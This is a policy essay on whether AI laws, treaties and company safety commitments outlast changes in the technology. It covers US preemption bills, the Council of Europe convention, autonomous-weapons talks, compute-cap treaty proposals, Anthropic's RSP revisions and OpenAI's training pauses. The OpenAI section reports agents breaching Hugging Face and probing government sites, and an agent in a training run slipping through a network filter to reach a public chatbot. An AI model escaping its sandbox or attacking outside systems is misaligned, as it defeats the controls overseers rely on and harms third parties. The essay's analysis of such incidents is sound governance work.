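In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Senators discussed cutting the period to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban would have set no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it blocked, so it would have worked as intended only if no harm that called for a state law appeared before 2035, or if Congress dealt with any that did.

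Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The main duties on these companies would also end after three years, so Congress would have to decide the future of the suspension and the duties at the same time.

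| Decision after three years | Federal audits | State laws on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Congress renews neither | End | Apply again |
| Congress renews both | Continue | Stay suspended |
| Congress renews only the preemption | End | Stay suspended |
| Congress renews only the audits | Continue | Apply again |

The first row shows what happens if Congress does nothing. Preemption generally suspends a state law without repealing it, so statutes such as California's SB 53 would become enforceable again without a new vote. They might be badly out of date, because state legislators have little reason to update a law the state can't enforce. In three years, the training compute of leading models would grow 91-fold at the historical rate, or 16-fold if it grew only as fast as the computing power of chips sold.

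Ending both parts together gives each side a reason to negotiate. If the law lapsed, companies would again face different rules in different states, and supporters of federal oversight would lose the audits. The danger, shown in the third row, is that companies persuade Congress to extend the preemption and let the audits expire. The result would be close to the 2025 ban, reached in two steps.

Three years is also a short time for a safety regime to last. Each company would go through at most six audits, and perhaps four if the government needed a year to get the system running. Auditors would hesitate to hire and train staff for a market that might disappear. If the most dangerous models arrived in the fourth year, the audits would already have ended unless Congress had extended them. The end date is useful if the audits turn out to be badly designed, but it would also end well-designed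 audits if Congress were deadlocked.

A safety group objected that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reports. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times, even though a Democrat had helped write it.

Congress has not passed the Obernolte-Trahan draft. In mid-September, Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to a law. By the end of that month, only a weak measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the November elections, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). Bills that this Congress hasn't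 passed die when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so the draft's supporters will probably have to start again. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' election gains, though a federal standard may follow.

### China's "interim" rules

China regulated generative AI much faster. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published a draft in April 2023. The regulator and six other agencies then issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. They dropped some of the draft's strictest demands, including one that companies retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating prohibited output.

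The label "interim" signals to companies that changes are likely, but it doesn't legally limit how long the measures last. They have no end date or scheduled review, so they stay in force until the agencies replace them. Because the measures have a low legal rank, the agencies that wrote them can revise them without the national legislature. The agencies can also add to them, as they did with rules on labeling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. Companies get less protection from sudden changes than they do under the AI Act, because no parliament or council of member governments has three months to object.

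## What do treaties do when the technology under them changes?

China's agencies can rewrite their interim measures on their own. A treaty is harder to change because it binds only governments that have agreed to it, and they must agree again to a new text. After negotiating a treaty, governments sign it, which expresses support but usually creates few duties. They bind themselves by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament, and it enters into force, or starts to apply, once enough of them have ratified. The parties can then amend it, which normally takes another round of ratifications, or withdraw, which normally takes only notice.

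### The AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. According to the Council of Europe, a committee began in 2019 to study whether such a treaty was feasible, a second committee took over in 2022 and drafted the text, and the treaty opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories, which include the United States, Britain and Japan.

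The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of three to four months. The EU is not a member, so at least four more governments have to ratify. If all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027, more than seven years after the work began.

ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, but it did not disrupt the convention as it did the EU's draft AI Act. The drafters had decided that the convention should not "regulate technology", so that it would last. It requires uses of AI to respect principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency, none of which depends on how a model works.

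The drawback is that national law has to supply the detail. Each party chooses how to handle private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while the EU declared that it would apply them through the AI Act. Two months later the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules without having to change the treaty. The convention also excludes national defense and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

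An amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government can block it. Any party can leave on three to four months' notice.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and others through separate protocols. Its parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

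The group met for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for human judgment and control over these weapons and describes them in terms meant to stay useful for years. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

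A group of seven countries then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The November conference did not mandate treaty negotiations, because its 128 parties decide by consensus and powers including the United States and Russia were opposed, although 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). The parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument and put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

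The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ministry is right that drafting a text goes further than listing its elements. But any party, including those building the weapons, can still refuse to make the text binding.

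Earlier protocols to the same treaty took about three years to enter into force. Governments adopted the one on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. If they adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028, it would probably take effect around the end of 2031, eighteen years after they agreed to discuss these weapons.

| Stage | AI convention | Protocol on autonomous weapons, if binding |
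|---|---|---|
| Preparatory talks | 2019 to 2022 | 2013 to 2026 |
| Drafting | 2022 to 2024 | 2027 to 2028 |
| From finished text to entry into force | at least 2.5 years | about 3 years |
| Amendment | every party must accept | 20 parties must accept, and it binds only those that do |
| Withdrawal | 3 to 4 months' notice | 1 year's notice |

In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the gap between the technology and its regulation had widened, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Governments that want to move faster can negotiate outside forums that require consensus. Those that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines took this route in October 1996 and signed a treaty fourteen months later. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbors of Russia, gave six months' notice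 in 2025 and left.

### Writing rules for unknown technology

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, defines what it bans by purpose. Its parties may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins, however they are made, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. When researchers first copied spliced genes in bacteria a year later, the ban already covered engineered germs, so its wording did not have to change.

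The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, but the treaty is difficult to enforce because the same laboratory and the same microbe can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons program, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

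The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. It defined such a defense as a system to counter those missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The two sides knew that other devices might one day do the same job, so they added Agreed Statement D, under which they would discuss specific limits on any future defenses based on "other physical principles".

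In 1983 President Reagan started a program to develop such defenses, including lasers in space, and in 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. The older reading relied on the word "currently", which implied that the list of components was only an example. Under that reading, lasers were missile defenses too, and Article V banned testing any missile defense based in space. The new reading relied on Statement D, which would have been largely unnecessary if the definition already covered future devices. Under the new one, lasers fell only under the statement, which restricted deployment but not development or testing.

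Each reading made sense of one passage but left another hard to explain. Congress refused to pay for tests that the older reading forbade, and the Clinton administration returned to that reading in 1993, eight years after the dispute began. The joint reviews that the treaty required every five years did not settle the question.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, mainly to build defenses against countries such as North Korea. Those defenses used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, all of which the treaty named. The treaty assumed that only the Soviet Union could threaten the United States with long-range missiles. That assumption failed, and no wording about physical principles could have fixed it.

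New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let inspectors count them. This worked well for weapons that fitted the treaty's categories. A new Russian glider was covered because it rides on a ballistic missile, which the treaty already counted, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. But the nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile that President Putin announced in 2018 fell outside the categories. Either side could raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the commission could not force the other side to accept a limit.

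New START took effect in 2011 with a ten-year term and one possible extension of up to five years. The US and Russian presidents extended it in 2021, two days before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor in place. Nearly all the weapons it counted still existed, so changes in technology had not made it obsolete.

| Treaty | What it limited | What it did about new technology | In force |
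|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | agents without a peaceful purpose | covered it from the start | since 1975 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | missile defenses, with a list of components | left limits to later agreement | 1972 to 2002 |
| New START | counted missiles, bombers and warheads | let either side raise it in a commission | 2011 to 2026 |

### One decision after 25 years

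The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce them forever before they had seen how the treaty worked. The drafters therefore required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

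The 1995 deadline for deciding whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without nuclear weapons something to bargain with. In May of that year, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger system of reviews every five years and the goal of completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

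Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text. Countries unhappy about this could no longer threaten to withhold an extension, because they had already granted a permanent one. Some governments had proposed rolling 25-year periods, which would have preserved that bargaining power but put the treaty at risk every 25 years.

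The 1995 conference could decide how long the treaty would last but could not rewrite it. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a program to enrich uranium. In response, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, and each country decides separately whether to accept it. Governments could update the inspections because most of the details were outside the treaty.

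### Treaties that would cap training compute

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the computing power used to train AI models. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require official approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover most new models like those the leading companies sell, though people could keep using existing ones. The agreement is meant to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades.

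The MIRI draft combines all three ways of writing for unknown technology. Article I bans superintelligence "by any means", which is a ban by purpose. The compute limits are numbers inspectors can check, as in New START. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and those restrictions may later expand to other approaches to AI, much as Statement D left room for other physical principles.

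Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. They keep the number of governments that must consent to a change small so that the agreement can respond quickly. Its limits can change after it takes effect, and they expect a real treaty to put such details in annexes, citing the separate inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency set the limits in discussion with the members and be allowed to lower them to offset better algorithms. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a cap and negotiations to create an agency that would enforce it.

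The cap would have to come down quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the research ban failed to slow this, after two years without an adjustment a run at the cap could match the ability of a 2025 run nine times as large. After four years it could match a 2025 run 81 times as large, or about 8 × 10^25 operations, four times what GPT-4 used.

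Delay before the treaty takes effect matters just as much. The AI convention will have taken at least five years from the start of drafting to entry into force. If the MIRI agreement took five years, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^21 to have the same effect as 10^24 in 2025, which is below the level at which the draft requires approval. On the slower estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the cap would still have to fall about 13-fold. Negotiators should therefore set the number last and reset it on the day the treaty starts.

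If the cap keeps falling, it will eventually come within reach of the chips that the draft lets people keep outside monitored buildings, up to 16 H100s or the equivalent. At half their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to perform 10^22. If progress continued at threefold a year, a run of 10^22 would be as good as a 2025 run of 10^24 after a little over four years. These unmonitored chips could then do in two weeks what inspectors were supposed to prevent, so Scher and colleagues are right that a cap on computing alone would not hold for long.

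In a council of two governments, either could block a change and keep the old cap in place, unless the treaty let one act alone. A fixed cap on training becomes looser each year, so a government that wanted a looser cap would only have to prolong the disagreement. American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, by contrast, became stricter whenever officials left them unchanged. It would be safer to have the cap fall each year unless the council agreed to stop it. A larger council might give more governments a veto, as in Geneva, unless it voted by majority, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can when they tighten its limits.

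Members could also disagree about what the cap covers. Scher and colleagues warn that a method that makes much better use of computing during fine-tuning, or while a model is answering, would endanger the agreement. A government that found one could argue that the cap covers only training, as the Reagan administration argued that Article V covered only components current in 1972. Others would point to the words "by any means" in Article I. The draft has a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions". Coalition members could also go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project. But the argument over lasers took eight years to settle, and threefold progress each year would compound to a factor of about 6,600 in that time.

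*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests configuring hardware so that large clusters cannot exceed a limit without authorization. If this worked, officials would still have to agree on a lower cap, but it could then take effect on the machines immediately.

Withdrawal would be fast by comparison. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. A government with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run the size of Grok-3's in three and a half months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips could leave too little time before a breakout, while destroying them and the factories might extend that time to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models.

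That choice also assumes that no existing model can substantially automate AI research. Scher and colleagues write that if such a model already exists, controls on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use models. In November 2025, they considered the training limits sufficient. The 2026 findings on coding agents from Epoch AI and from Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the assumption still holds, so negotiators would need to check it again before signing anything.

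## Do AI companies' charters and safety policies last long enough?

A company can drop a public promise on the day it decides to, whereas a government leaving a treaty usually has to give months of notice, which leaves the other members time to respond. Statutes tend to stay in force after their assumptions stop being true because so many people have to agree to a change, but company promises are more likely to end before the danger they address arrives because often only the company has to agree.

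### Who has to agree

AI companies limit their own choices in several ways, which differ mainly in who must agree to a change. Frontier safety policies are a company's published rules on what it will do when its models reach given levels of dangerous capability. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish these policies, but the companies still decide most of the content.

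| Commitment | Example | Who must agree to a change | Recent pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | OpenAI's charter of 2018 | OpenAI | No procedure |
| Frontier safety policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting a trust | As little as 27 days between versions |
| Contract | OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft | Both companies | New terms in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
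| Corporate structure | The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | OpenAI, its main investors and, in practice, two state attorneys general | Ten months |
| Trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, or a large majority of shareholders | |

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

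Only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, so no outsider could invoke the promise. The company still treated it as a safeguard in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it beside a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

Both safeguards are now gone or fading. OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit its earlier promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman, the chief executive, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is a coherent reason to dislike the old promise, since joining forces with the leading project would concentrate power. But it does not address the worry about a race, which was hypothetical in 2018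 and obvious by 2026.

OpenAI removed the cap on returns when it restructured in October 2025. The company said it needed far more capital than investors would supply on the old terms. Critics, including former employees, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from leaving its nonprofit parent's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both officials. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the new company's directors.

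OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that "safely" disappeared around the restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces the deletion to the 2024 version, a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. That sentence nearly matches the opening of the 2018 charter, so OpenAI went back to old wording instead of writing a laxer mission.

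### The AGI clause

Microsoft's license from OpenAI once covered only technology short of AGI, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of ordinary commercial control.

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on people agreeing on what counts as AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately tied the term to about $100 billion in profits, which measures commercial success and is a poor guide to danger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in early 2025 that declaring an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached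 AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue to 2030 whatever its technology achieved.

As in the EU's Digital Omnibus, fixed dates had replaced the trigger because both sides could plan around them. A contract is harder to change than a charter, but it lasts only while at least one party wants it to, and the public, which the clause was supposed to protect, was not a party.

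### Anthropic's policy in nine versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protections at each level. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research center. The dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

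| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promise to pause; exception for an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; threshold for AI research split in two |
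| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; adds a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2 to July 8, 2026 | Four revisions that keep the structure of 3.0 |

Anthropic widened the exception to its promise to delay development before it dropped the promise. In 2023, the exception covered something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, it also covered a careless competitor. The third version of the policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do on its own. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

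Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, so tests could show that a model might be dangerous without settling the matter. No single company could provide some of the protections required at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The industry had also not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

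The first two reasons concern tests and protections that did not work as planned, which is a normal ground for revision. The third is harder to accept. A unilateral promise matters most when other companies don't follow it, so the fact that they didn't cannot by itself show that the promise was a mistake. Anthropic must also argue that stopping would make the world less safe. That depends on whether a company at the front can do safety work, or influence governments, in ways that a company that has stopped cannot. GovAI notes that policies like the RSP became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which is some evidence for Anthropic's position, but those policies had that influence while they still contained the promise to pause.

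Critics have made different complaints. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He thus accepted Anthropic's account of the facts and found it alarming. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether there had ever been a unilateral promise. One conceded that an earlier essay on such "if-then" commitments didn't explicitly describe a unilateral pause, but found it odd to read the essay as allowing a company to carry on whenever its rivals did.

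The harshest criticism came on November 18, 2026, in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement that it should have kept the pause.

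### The trust after the share sale

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, that is supposed to outlast any one policy. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of the company's directors. The directors they had chosen became a majority in April 2026, two months too late for that majority to affect version 3.0 of the RSP. The trustees also have no direct veto over the policy, since the board only has to consult them.

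Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. When the company went public on November 19, 2026, it sold about 980 million shares, only about 5% of the company and too few for the buyers to overrule the trust. The risk could grow over time as employees and early investors who accepted the trust sell to funds that never chose it. If the 2023 override carried over into the public company, the trust's security depends on what share of the votes the founders and other supporters keep.

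### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published AI principles with a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International saw the change as removing a clear limit just as military demand for AI was growing.

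Almost nothing in Google's pledge depended on how AI worked, so advances in AI could not make it obsolete. Google may have been right to change its mind about the politics, but better models don't explain that change of values or interests.

Anthropic also kept a commitment on military work in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. It refused the Pentagon's demand to remove contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The limits were short and specific, and violations would have been easy to see, whereas the promise to pause depended on tests whose results Anthropic itself found ambiguous.

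### Telling an update from an abandoned promise

When a company announces a change to a commitment, a justified update can look much like a broken promise, because companies describe both as learning from experience. Three things help tell them apart: whether a fact the promise relied on has changed in a way outsiders can check, whether something else now guards against the same danger, and whether the promise was about to become hard to keep.

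| Change | Did a fact about AI change? | What guards against the danger now? | Was the promise about to cost something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | No | General commitments to human oversight and international law | Yes, military contracts |
| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | No public evidence | The rest of the security standard | Yes, the standard applied eight days later |
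| AGI clause, 2025 and 2026 | In part: AGI proved hard to define | Nothing in its place | Yes, for Microsoft and investors |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | In part: its tests proved ambiguous | Risk reports and outside review | Probably |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, April 2026 | No | Nothing in its place | Possibly |

By these tests, Google's change is the clearest abandonment, though Google explained it openly. Anthropic's February revision is mixed. Ambiguous tests were a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, and adding outside review was an improvement, but a report cannot stop a training run. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause and let outside reviewers decide whether the conditions were met.

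The answers also depend on timing. In February 2026, no company had yet publicly placed a model at its highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did so in September, a little over six months later. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months (L), and a danger of the kind it was written for arrived after about 35 (H).

### Triggers that fired

Company policies have sometimes worked as written. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. It could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could. The protections included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make the model's weights harder to steal. The trigger worked because the policy treated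 uncertainty as a reason for caution. But Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet eight days earlier, when version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

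In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. It also began monitoring all of Astra's use of tools, which takes roughly 20% of the computing it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on September 1.

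A second pause followed a failure on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI explained that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed this could not happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause lasted until October 1 and that frontier training now has no live internet access. OpenAI therefore took eleven days to revise a false assumption, faster than any regulator discussed so far could have done.

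*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company wanted structured safety documents to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That update is justified if the new text is as strict as the company's conduct in September.

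OpenAI's two pauses, made while its competitors kept going, weaken but don't refute the argument that no company can stop alone. OpenAI was fixing security gaps that it could expect to close within weeks, while Anthropic's old promise could have meant stopping for as long as a safeguard remained out of reach. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior behind OpenAI's pause, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called in September for the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the company's own contribution is to give outside evaluators desks, badges and freedom to publish, and Amodei asks Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss safety.

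### Perplexity as a shared limit

A joint limit would need a common measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the i-th actual token the probability p_i, then over N tokens

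loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as loss (log-perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while calling more broadly for limits on how far superintelligence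 may exceed people.

This is the design of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which tied a capability limit to a required safeguard, except that several companies would commit to it together. It improves on the training-compute thresholds in the statutes because loss, unlike a count of operations, reflects gains in algorithmic efficiency during pretraining. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

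Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

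Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

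Ivanov quantifies the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would still bring about a year of normal progress (8 to 18 months). Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to those companies, and the estimate could be too low, because companies under a limit would invest more in methods the limit doesn't cover. A limit that halved the speed of progress would still be worth having, but anyone who treated it as a ceiling on capability would be wrong within months.

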